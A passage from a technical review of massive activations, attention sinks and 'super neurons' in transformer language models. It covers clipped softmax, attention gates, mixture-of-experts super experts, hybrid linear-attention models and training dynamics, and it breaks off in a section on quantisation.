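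The same study then gave the added key a fixed, nonzero value vector. With a vector of length 20 in a single channel, the share of heads with a sink on the added key fell from 73.34 to 1.51 percent, and sinks returned to the first token in 25.88 percent of heads. Longer vectors also brought back the massive activations. The loss hardly changed. It seems that heads attend by default to a target that adds very little, and that the model forms its own if the one provided adds too much.

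### Letting a head do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, had already proposed that large activations help attention heads do nothing when they have nothing useful to add. To do this, a head must put its attention on tokens that contribute little to its output. In BERT, more than 97 percent of the outliers they recorded were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. A head linked to the most frequent outlier channel put most of its attention on such tokens. Their value vectors were close to zero, so the head's output was also close to zero.

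Their explanation for the size of the outliers rests on the exponential function in attention, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a sink competes with $n$ other tokens that all have the same score, and the head wants to leave them only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the attention. The sink's score must exceed theirs by

$$\ln\frac{n(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

For one token to leave 1,000 others only 1 percent of the attention, its score must exceed theirs by 11.5. Leaving them 0.1 percent takes a gap of 13.8, and leaving them none would take an infinite gap. Normalisation limits the size of the attention block's input, so the feed-forward layer before it must output very large values to produce a wide gap.

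Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with a "clipped softmax", which stretches the attention weights and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. BERT's largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and its perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. As the explanation predicts, stretching only the upper end, so that weights could reach exactly one but not zero, left the largest activation at 741.

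Clipping worked less well in OPT, a family of models that, like Llama, predict the next token. In the version with 125 million parameters, perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29, and Bondarenko and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that a token early in the text divides its attention among only a few others, so its weights are larger and rarely fall below a fixed cut-off. A learned gate that can shut off a head's output worked better, reducing the largest activation from 340 to 8.7 and perplexity to 15.55. In OPT-1.3B, the gate reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67, while perplexity barely changed, from 12.13 to 12.21.

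Their prediction that outliers should keep growing as training continues has held up less well. They reason that a weight that never reaches zero always leaves some pressure to widen the gap. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0 to 63.3 percent, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. This is a single pair of runs, and weight decay, which keeps the largest activation much smaller, may have limited the growth.

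Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In their example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A super neuron can't cause this default attention to BOS, because the head is in the model's first layer, before any feed-forward layer has run. The BOS token's own embedding is apparently enough to produce it.

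### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues think that doing nothing serves a larger purpose. After many layers of attention, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful, which they call over-mixing. If $v_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $v_j^{(L)}$ the final vector of token $j$, then the effect of a small change in one on the other satisfies

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

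$C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and each path from $i$ to $j$ contributes one factor per layer, based on the attention weights along it. If each layer has one head that puts 90 percent of its attention on the sink, a path that moves between ordinary tokens three times picks up a factor of at most 0.001.

This is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't prove that the real influence shrinks. It also doesn't account for changes in the attention weights when a token changes.

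The experiments are consistent with this. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without a BOS token than with one. They also expected larger models to need stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average is 46.0 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73.5 percent at 70 billion and 78.3 percent at 405 billion.

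The Gemma result is hard to interpret because the model normally receives a BOS token, and removing it may cause other damage. Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with BOS always in first position. Its loss was 2.69 with BOS, but removing BOS raised the loss to 7.56 and eliminated the sinks. A model trained without a fixed BOS token had a loss of 2.70 on plain text and formed a sink at whatever token came first.

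### Compressing the representation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to a drop in entropy in the middle layers of many models. They put the vectors of all tokens into one matrix $X$ and calculate how the vectors' total squared length divides among perpendicular directions. Entropy is low when nearly all of the squared length lies along one direction. Across six models, changes in the length of the BOS vector and changes in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

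They prove that a massive activation must have this effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction carries at least as much as the first token's own direction does, so the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first.

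The theorem is correct, but we can learn little from it about the other tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector has a length of about 2,968. Even alongside 1,000 other tokens whose channels have a root mean square of 0.3, it would account for 96 percent of the total squared length, so entropy would be low even if the other 1,000 vectors pointed in unrelated directions. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the spike in Llama-3-8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

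They also argue that compression is useful. Simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors do best with vectors from layers between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the model, while next-token prediction keeps improving up to the last layer. This shows that compression and the best classifier results occur at similar depths, but not that one causes the other. A better test would leave the first token out of the entropy calculation and check whether removing the spike makes the classifiers worse.

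### Seven-billion-parameter models with other designs

Training a model from scratch is the most direct way to find out whether it needs massive activations. Sun and colleagues did this in their 2026 ICML paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and they changed one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads in which one early token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

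| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SwiGLU, RMSNorm before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, input normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ungated feed-forward layers (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
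| A single linear layer as the feed-forward layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Per-channel gate on attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The extra RMSNorm, which Gemma-2 also has, cut the largest activation by 86 percent but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a spike can't shrink the token's other channels as it does with RMSNorm. The model with DynamicTanh still formed even more sinks, so something else must make the first token's key distinctive.

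Whether these models still have massive activations depends on the definition. Only one design stays below the 2024 paper's threshold of 100, but that paper's definition also compares the value with the median, which the table doesn't include. It is therefore safer to say that the activations are much smaller than to say that the models have no massive activations.

The two designs with poor perplexity have no hidden neurons, so they can't have super neurons. One is made only of attention blocks, and the other replaces each feed-forward layer with a single linear layer. The attention-only model still formed sinks in 73.9 percent of its heads and had activations of 637. In both designs, the large values built up gradually over several layers, whereas SwiGLU and GELU produced them in a single step. Super neurons thus look like an efficient way to produce a spike, but not the only one.

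Sun and colleagues report only one perplexity for each design, without repeated runs, so a difference of 0.1 could be chance. They also list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes 10 billion tokens, not the 100 billion they state, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also tested a model that normalises the residual stream itself after each block. Sinks appeared in 13.54 percent of its heads, compared with 18.18 percent in the standard 60-million-parameter model. Large values still formed just before each normalisation, but they no longer stayed in the stream.

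### Normalising each head, and dropping the sum to one

Li and colleagues target the step that they believe sets off the super neuron. Since they trace its firing to the unusually variable attention output at the first token, they normalise the output of every head before the heads' outputs are combined:

$$\hat o_t^{(h)}=\frac{o_t^{(h)}}{\mathrm{RMS}(o_t^{(h)})}\odot\lambda$$

Here $o_t^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at token $t$, and $\lambda$ is a learned scale that all heads share. They trained models with 152 million parameters, using four random seeds for each design:

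| | Standard | Head-wise RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.781 ± 0.011 | 2.742 ± 0.007 |
| Dominance ratio of the first token | 82.7 ± 8.1 | 33.7 ± 2.7 |
| Effective rank | 343.7 ± 15.6 | 446.0 ± 5.4 |

The improvement in loss corresponds to about 4 percent lower perplexity and is several times larger than the variation between seeds. The dominance ratio (largest magnitude over mean magnitude) is 33.7, much lower than before, but normally distributed values would give only about 4 in a model of this width, so the first token still stands out.

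Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the tokens' vectors occupy. It rose while the loss fell, which counts against the idea that models need the compression that massive activations cause. The same caution applies as before, because a single huge vector can lower effective rank by itself.

Li and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each attention weight separately:

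$$a_{t,s}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}$$

The attention weights no longer have to add up to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks became much weaker and the dominance ratio stayed low, but the model learned more slowly than the standard one and ended with a higher loss, so removing sinks does not in itself improve a model. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to unstable training, because the size of the output now depends on the length of the text. If all scores are zero, each weight is 0.5, and the weights add up to 5 at the tenth token but 500 at the thousandth.

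### Gates

A gate gives a head an explicit way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $Y$ by a number between 0 and 1 for every channel:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $X$ is the normalised vector of the token that is attending, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They compared many versions of this in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. Each version trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

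| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to the first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors instead | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Cannot close below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

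The last row is the best evidence in the table for the do-nothing explanation. When the gate can't close, the model keeps its sink and most of its massive activations. Gating the value vectors removes most of the massive activations but leaves a substantial sink, so here again sinks don't require massive activations.

The per-channel gate also improved benchmark scores, for example from 58.79 to 60.82 on MMLU and from 52.92 to 55.27 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The number of parameters doesn't explain the gain. The per-channel gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953. The per-head gate lowered it much further with just 1.6 million.

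However, the gain may come from making the attention block more expressive rather than from removing sinks. In standard attention, nothing separates the value and output matrices, so they amount to a single low-rank matrix. A gate between them makes the block more expressive. Qiu and colleagues found that applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which has the same effect, also lowered perplexity, to 5.847. Li and colleagues had found that the same kind of normalisation improved loss in a much smaller model.

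Sun and colleagues confirmed the main result in their 7-billion-parameter model and tested gates that depended on different inputs. A per-head gate based on the token's current vector cut the sink ratio to 6.4 percent. The ratio stayed at 41.1 percent when the gate depended only on the token's position, and was 31.1 percent when it depended only on the token's original embedding. They conclude that a model without a built-in gate uses a sink as one, since a sink lets a head contribute more or less depending on the context.

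Li and colleagues suggest why a gate on attention would also affect a feed-forward layer. In the early layer they examined, gate scores were lowest at the start of the text and rose with position. This evened out the variance of the attention output between the first token and later ones, so the first token would no longer stand out when it reached the super neuron.

Gated models count against the claim that sinks are necessary to prevent over-mixing, but not against the broader idea that models have to limit mixing, because a closed gate stops a head from adding information just as a sink does. Gated models also perform well on long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested models on RULER, a long-text benchmark, before and after extending them to 128,000 tokens. Before the extension, the gated model scored 79.77 and the standard one 79.50 at 32,000 tokens. After it, they scored 58.82 and 31.65 at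 128,000 tokens.

### Favouring nearby text

Sun and colleagues propose that massive activations and sinks have separate functions. A massive activation leaves the first token with nearly the same vector in every text, so they describe massive activations as "implicit parameters" that later layers can use. Sinks, in their view, help heads concentrate on nearby text. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token has little left for distant tokens.

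To test this, they changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss:

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
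| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Once the early positions no longer counted, sinks became rare, while the largest activation grew about tenfold in two of the four runs. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks exist mainly to help the model predict from short contexts.

This conclusion is weakened by the fact that the sink ratio was calculated on sequences of 64 tokens, while the last four models never had to make good predictions in the first thousand positions. These models may still have sinks later in a text, which would also make the enormous activations less puzzling. Measuring attention from positions beyond 2,048 would settle the question.

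Barbero and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect of context length. Their 120-million-parameter models formed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts, and more when trained on longer ones. The effect levelled off at longer lengths, which could be why Sun and colleagues saw little change between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The two studies also differed in method, since Barbero and colleagues made the longest texts longer, while Sun and colleagues removed short contexts from the loss.

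### Whether massive activations help training

There is little evidence that massive activations stabilize training, and some evidence that they destabilize it. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using two learning rates. A higher learning rate makes larger changes to the model at each step, which can speed up training but can also make it fail.

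| Design | Perplexity at a rate of 0.004 | Perplexity at a rate of 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.421 | 9.195 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | – | 7.407 |
| Per-channel gate | 7.288 | 7.325 |

In a longer run with larger batches, the standard model failed completely at the higher learning rate, while the gated model reached its best perplexity. Both changes that helped also shrink massive activations.

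Qiu and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may be the link. Their models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values around 1,000 are 4 apart, so adding 0.2 to 1,000 changes nothing. However, this affects only a few channels at a few tokens, and it isn't clear that it would be enough to upset training. The idea is more plausible because Fishman and colleagues had earlier traced a breakdown in 8-bit training to a few hidden neurons with extreme activations.

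But large activations don't always cause trouble. Sun and colleagues trained models with activations of around 40,000 that finished with a perplexity of 10.1, the same as the standard model. Gates and extra normalisation also change many things besides the size of the largest activation, so the greater stability could have another cause.

Sun and colleagues see the sink ratio as a sign that training is going well. When the learning rate was too low, perplexity was 11.8 and only 18.6 percent of heads had a sink. Good training may produce sinks in a standard model, but a higher sink ratio doesn't reliably indicate a better model. When they kept the learning rate high to the end, the sink ratio rose to 56.8 percent but perplexity worsened to 10.7. In the 60-million-parameter models of *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of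 heads with a sink from 18.18 to 41.08 percent, but the loss also rose, from 3.73 to 3.80.

### Dependence without necessity

A model comes to depend on whatever provides its default during training. The models with learned keys and values lost much of their performance when researchers removed them, even though standard models never have them. Barbero and colleagues' model with a fixed BOS token failed without it, but a model trained without the token did as well as the first model did with it. Collapse after removing a super neuron fits the same pattern, since with different training the later layers might have learned to work with something other than a massive activation.

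None of these training studies looked for super neurons directly. They measured the largest activations and the attention patterns, neither of which reliably shows whether a model has super neurons. For example, in a model with an extra RMSNorm after each block, a hidden neuron could still fire very strongly at the first token, because the normalisation would shrink the result before it reached the stream. Without its learned scale factors, that RMSNorm would limit each block's contribution to 64 per channel in a model with 4,096 channels. Reaching the observed activation of 520 would then take contributions from at least nine blocks, or a large learned scale in a single block. Ranking the hidden neurons of such a model by activation would show which of these explanations is right.

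The attention-only model and the one with linear layers are the two clear cases of working language models that can't have super neurons. Both predicted text worse than the standard model, but nobody has shown that the lack of super neurons was the cause, since both designs also lack everything else that ordinary feed-forward layers do.

The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Li and colleagues tested head-wise RMSNorm at 152 million parameters and say that larger models need to be tested next. The tests of clipped softmax and early gates used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues used the most training data, 3.5 trillion tokens, but on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The gate improved that model's perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130. The Llama 3.1 results suggest that sinks get stronger as models get larger, so a replacement that works at 7 billion parameters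 might not work as well at 400 billion.

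## Searching models of other designs and at other stages of training

Super neurons are easiest to find when each layer has one feed-forward network and the spike stays in the residual stream once it has formed. Many newer models lack one of these properties. Mixture-of-experts models have many feed-forward networks in each layer, and models that use full attention in only some layers can form and cancel a spike several times.

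### Finding the first token's expert

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small matrix called the router scores every expert for each token. Only the experts with the top $k$ scores run, and the layer adds

$$\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} G_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

to the stream, where $G_e$ is the score of expert $e$. Hidden neuron $j$ of that expert therefore contributes $G_e\,a_j d_j$. It contributes nothing if the router doesn't pick its expert, and very little if the score is close to zero.

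The search needs one extra step in a mixture-of-experts model. After finding the spike layer, one looks up which expert the router picks for the first token, then ranks the neurons inside that expert as in a dense model. A single run with a BOS token is enough for both steps.

Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts for each token. Oh and colleagues found that in the spike layer the router assigns nearly all the probability for BOS to one expert, so the second hardly matters. They call the dominant expert "expert 4 of layer 2", counting from one. Counting from zero, it is expert 3 of layer 1.

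Some models, including DeepSeek's, also have shared experts that process every token. The router never chooses these, so they need a separate check.

### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), find "super experts" without examining the router. They identify the layers where massive activations form. For each expert, they then record the largest magnitude in the output of its down-projection over a set of texts. A super expert must be in one of those layers, and its largest magnitude must be in the top 0.5 percent across all experts and at least a tenth of the overall maximum.

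In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 48 layers of 128 experts, the three largest values are 744, 540 and 430. The fourth is 63.5, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. It matters more in DeepSeek-R1, where the tenth value is 67.0 and the cut-off is 61.6. Su and colleagues found the same number of super experts at every threshold they tried in three models, but they did not include DeepSeek-R1 in that test. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, and several are in the middle of the model.

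They then made each model skip its super experts:

| Model | Super experts removed | Mean score | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 → 49.38 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 → 43.90 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 → 55.00 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 → 4.02 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
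| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 → 1.81 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

The last two rows use harder benchmarks that require long written answers. Removing the same number of random experts from the same layers changed each mean by half a point or less.

The damage depends heavily on the type of task. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 79.50 to 76.05 percent. With reasoning, its score on MATH-500 fell from 88 to 1.4 percent, and nearly every answer repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so it must usually have failed to give an answer. Its perplexity rose only modestly, which again shows that a model can be seriously damaged without a large rise in perplexity.

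Removing all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B also eliminated its massive activations. Su and colleagues measured the share of its original attention that the first token lost in each head, then averaged over heads. The loss was around 90 percent or more across the layers. At a 90 percent loss, a head that had given the first token 80 percent of its attention would give it 8 percent afterwards.

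### Single neurons inside the experts

Su and colleagues did trace the super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B to single neurons, using the method that Yu and colleagues developed for super weights:

| Layer (from zero) | Expert | Hidden neuron | Channel it writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 711 | 940 |
| 2 | 92 | 59 | 940 |
| 3 | 82 | 423 | 940 |

Each layer has 128 experts with 768 hidden neurons each, for a total of 98,304. The spike builds up over three consecutive layers, with one neuron in each adding to the same channel, whereas in Llama-2-7B it forms in a single layer.

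The test of these neurons is much weaker than the test of whole experts. After the removal, the model got stuck repeating "Wait, no, that's not" while solving $3x+7=25$, but Su and colleagues give no benchmark scores. Their text and tables also differ on whether they removed three weights or three neurons. For Mixtral, Oh and colleagues had already listed the most active neurons in the first token's expert, with neuron 7310 at the top. Neither group lists neurons for the DeepSeek models.

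In the same appendix, Su and colleagues report four super weights in the dense model Llama-3.2-1B, all belonging to neuron 1417, which Mao and colleagues had also identified. Removing them made the model produce strings of meaningless syllables. Subramanian and colleagues had seen no effect in this model after removing weights they chose by size, so they probably removed the wrong ones. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and is built on Llama 2, the super neuron is again 7890, and it writes to channels 1415 and 2533.

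Su and colleagues suggest that super experts help a model detect where a text ends. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, on Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely linked to neuron 1417 were active at the end-of-text token. But the evidence for a special role in ending text is weak, because this neuron also fires at almost any first token and badly damaged models often repeat text endlessly.

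### Models that mix linear and full attention

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which becomes expensive in long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$S_t=F_t\,S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_t\,S_t$$

Here $F_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains. These layers have no softmax forcing the weights to add up to one, so they don't need a sink. Hybrid models such as Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 use full attention only every few layers.

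*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) was the first systematic study of massive activations in models that combine linear and full attention. It examined five kinds of linear attention in models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. When one layer in twelve used full attention, large values built up just before each full-attention layer and faded after it. Su and colleagues call these "pre-attention spikes". Across 500 texts, the largest value in each run of linear layers was in the last layer at least 99.4 percent of the time.

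When more layers use full attention, the activations stay high between the spikes and form "inter-spike plateaus". The study measures this by dividing the activation in the layers between two spikes by the weaker spike. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, this ratio was 7 to 27 percent when one layer in twelve used full attention and 78 to 93 percent when one in three did. A standard transformer, which uses full attention in every layer, has one plateau across most of its depth.

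The best evidence that the spikes are tied to full attention comes from models that Su and colleagues trained with a single full-attention layer at different depths. The spike moved with that layer. They also followed a single channel in one model, where layer 11 wrote the large value, the token became a sink in the full-attention layer 12, and that layer then mostly cancelled the value. A search for super neurons in a hybrid model should therefore cover the layers before every full-attention layer instead of stopping at the first spike.

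Ranking tokens by magnitude is unreliable in hybrid models. In Llama-2-7B, the first token has the largest value in nearly every middle layer, so a plot of the maximum follows one token. In a hybrid, the first token's value may be 500 before a full-attention layer and 3 after it, while a comma's value is 8 (these numbers are invented). The plot would then switch from the first token to the comma, and its curve would match neither token's values across layers.

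The study's alternative is to choose the token by attention and then keep it fixed. For a text of $T$ tokens, it picks

$$t^\star=\arg\max_{t<T}\;\frac{1}{N\,(T-t)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{q>t}A_{q,t}$$

where $A_{q,t}$ is the attention that token $q$ gives to token $t$ and $N$ is the number of full-attention heads in the model. It then records the largest value of token $t^\star$ at every depth. Dividing by $T-t$ corrects for early tokens being visible to more later ones. However, the average for the second-to-last token rests on a single query, so a strong link between the last two tokens could produce a false sink. Requiring a minimum number of later tokens would avoid this.

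These spikes matter for performance. Setting the first token's four largest values to zero before every full-attention layer lowered average accuracy across six models and ten tasks from 51.63 to 29.43 percent. Accuracy on everyday physical reasoning barely fell, but accuracy on the hardest test of finding a detail in a long text dropped from 36.93 to 4.27 percent. Su and colleagues also tried zeroing four random channels in two models, which had little effect.

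The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. But the study tracked values in the residual stream, so it does not show whether a few hidden neurons write each spike.

### When massive activations appear during training

The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each of its nine Pythia models, saved between training steps 0 and 143,000, which makes Pythia well suited to this question. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) used at least 37 checkpoints per model. They ran ten texts through each checkpoint and divided the largest value in each layer by the median.

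The models had no massive activations at the start of training. By the end, the ratio of the largest activation to the median had reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In early and late layers, the ratio typically peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then fell. In middle layers, it was still rising when training ended. The ratio may fall because the median grows, even if the largest activation doesn't shrink.

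One curve fits both shapes:

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x}\log x+K,\qquad x=\gamma t+t_0$$

The logarithm produces the rise, and the exponential produces the later decline. $A$ sets the height, $\lambda$ sets the rate of decay, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ set the timing, and $K$ is the level the curve eventually approaches. The average $R^2$ over all 188 layers was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. Five adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

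Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five parameters from the model's design and the layer's position. The best $R^2$ on held-out layers was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\lambda$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which most influences when the peak comes. A model's design therefore gives some help in predicting how large the ratio will be, but little in predicting when it will peak.

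Even the result for $K$ needs caution. In layers where the ratio is still rising at the last checkpoint, $K$ describes a level nobody has observed. The test layers also seem to come from the same nine models as the training layers, which would make prediction easier than for a new model.

The strongest predictor of $K$ was the number of attention heads relative to the model's width, and fewer heads predicted a higher $K$. Sun and colleagues' training experiments are consistent with this, since their model with fewer, wider heads had larger massive activations.

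### Following a neuron's weights

No published study appears to have followed a known super neuron's weights through training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured only the residual stream. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared training with and without an attention gate. With the gate, the first token came to dominate both attention and the representations much less, but the paper didn't examine individual neurons either.

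Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came closer, with 21 checkpoints covering 20,000 steps. They identified the massive channels at the end of training and traced them back through the earlier checkpoints. But their measure of gain combines all the hidden neurons that write to a channel, so it can't show when one neuron's vectors grew long or began to align. Fishman and colleagues did track a single neuron's vectors, but that neuron may not have been a super neuron.

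In another experiment, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave the gate and up matrices random orthogonal values and froze them, which should leave no neuron with unusually long or aligned input vectors. The model still developed 11 massive channels, although its largest activation was 681 instead of about 2,270. Perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. This was a single run, but it suggests that super neurons in Li and colleagues' sense make spikes larger and aren't needed to produce them.

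Following a neuron through a training run would be fairly easy, because its index stays the same. The Allen Institute has published intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and Yu and colleagues have located super weights in two of those models. One could start with a super neuron found in the final model and measure the lengths of its vectors, their alignment and its largest output weights at each earlier checkpoint.

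### Released models with gates or learned sinks

Several recent models include the changes that weakened massive activations in training experiments. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four released models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no gate or learned sink, the first token had values above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423. In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with gated attention, the largest value was 38.5.

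Qwen3-Next still had one channel, 1572, with fairly large values at nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues call this a "residual sink". It resembles Dettmers and colleagues' outlier features more than the output of a super neuron, which appears at only a few tokens.

A gate doesn't necessarily remove the whole pattern. The 2026 hybrid study found both spikes and plateaus in Qwen3.5, which also has gated full attention. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers in their plots, so spikes in Qwen3-Next that last only a few layers could look smaller than they are.

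The evidence on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family from 2025, is contradictory. Each of its heads has a learned number $b$ that takes part in the softmax:

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{r\le t}e^{z_{t,r}}}$$

where $z_{t,s}$ is the usual attention score. A large $b$ lets a head give little attention to any real token. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappear from real tokens in gpt-oss. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the 20-billion-parameter version still relies on them at BOS, because the learned sink has no value vector and so can't add a constant to the output.

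In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, a learned key with a value of zero removed massive activations from small models, which is evidence against that reason. However, a learned key gives each query a different score, while $b$ is the same for every query. Differences in the inputs could also explain the disagreement. A good first check would be to run the same gpt-oss model with and without a BOS token and plot each layer separately.

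The 2026 survey by Su and colleagues lists two more models with countermeasures. MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned sink, and LongCat-Flash was trained with an extra penalty to suppress sinks and massive activations.

Nobody appears to have searched the models with a gate, a learned sink or such a penalty for super neurons. Among the models below, researchers have published hidden neurons only for Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B:

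| Model | Relevant design | Massive activations | Published hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | experts | yes | 7310 and four others |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | experts | yes | 711, 59, 423 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | experts, some shared | yes | none |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | experts | yes | none |
| Qwen3.5 | hybrid, attention gate | spikes and plateaus | none |
| Qwen3-Next | hybrid, attention gate | none prominent | none |
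| gpt-oss | learned sink | disputed | none |

As with the experimental models, the lack of massive activations in Qwen3-Next doesn't rule out super neurons. Checking would require ranking the hidden neurons in each expert that processes the first token, including any shared experts.

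## Handling super neurons when compressing, fine-tuning or studying a model

Super neurons cause trouble for anyone who rounds a model's numbers, removes its neurons, trains it further or analyses its activations. Most of the trouble arises because methods treat all values alike, although a few are thousands of times larger than the rest.

### Quantisation

Quantisation usually rounds a group of numbers to one evenly spaced grid. With $N$ bits the grid has $2^N$ levels, so the distance between neighbouring levels is

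$$\Delta=\frac{\max-\min}{2^N-1}$$

(Yu and colleagues print $2^{N-1}-1$ in the denominator, which would leave half the levels unused.)

Suppose five hidden neurons have these activations at the first token, and one of them is a super neuron:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 500 |
| All five rounded to 8 bits | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 500 |
| 500 held out, the rest rounded to 8 bits | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 500 |

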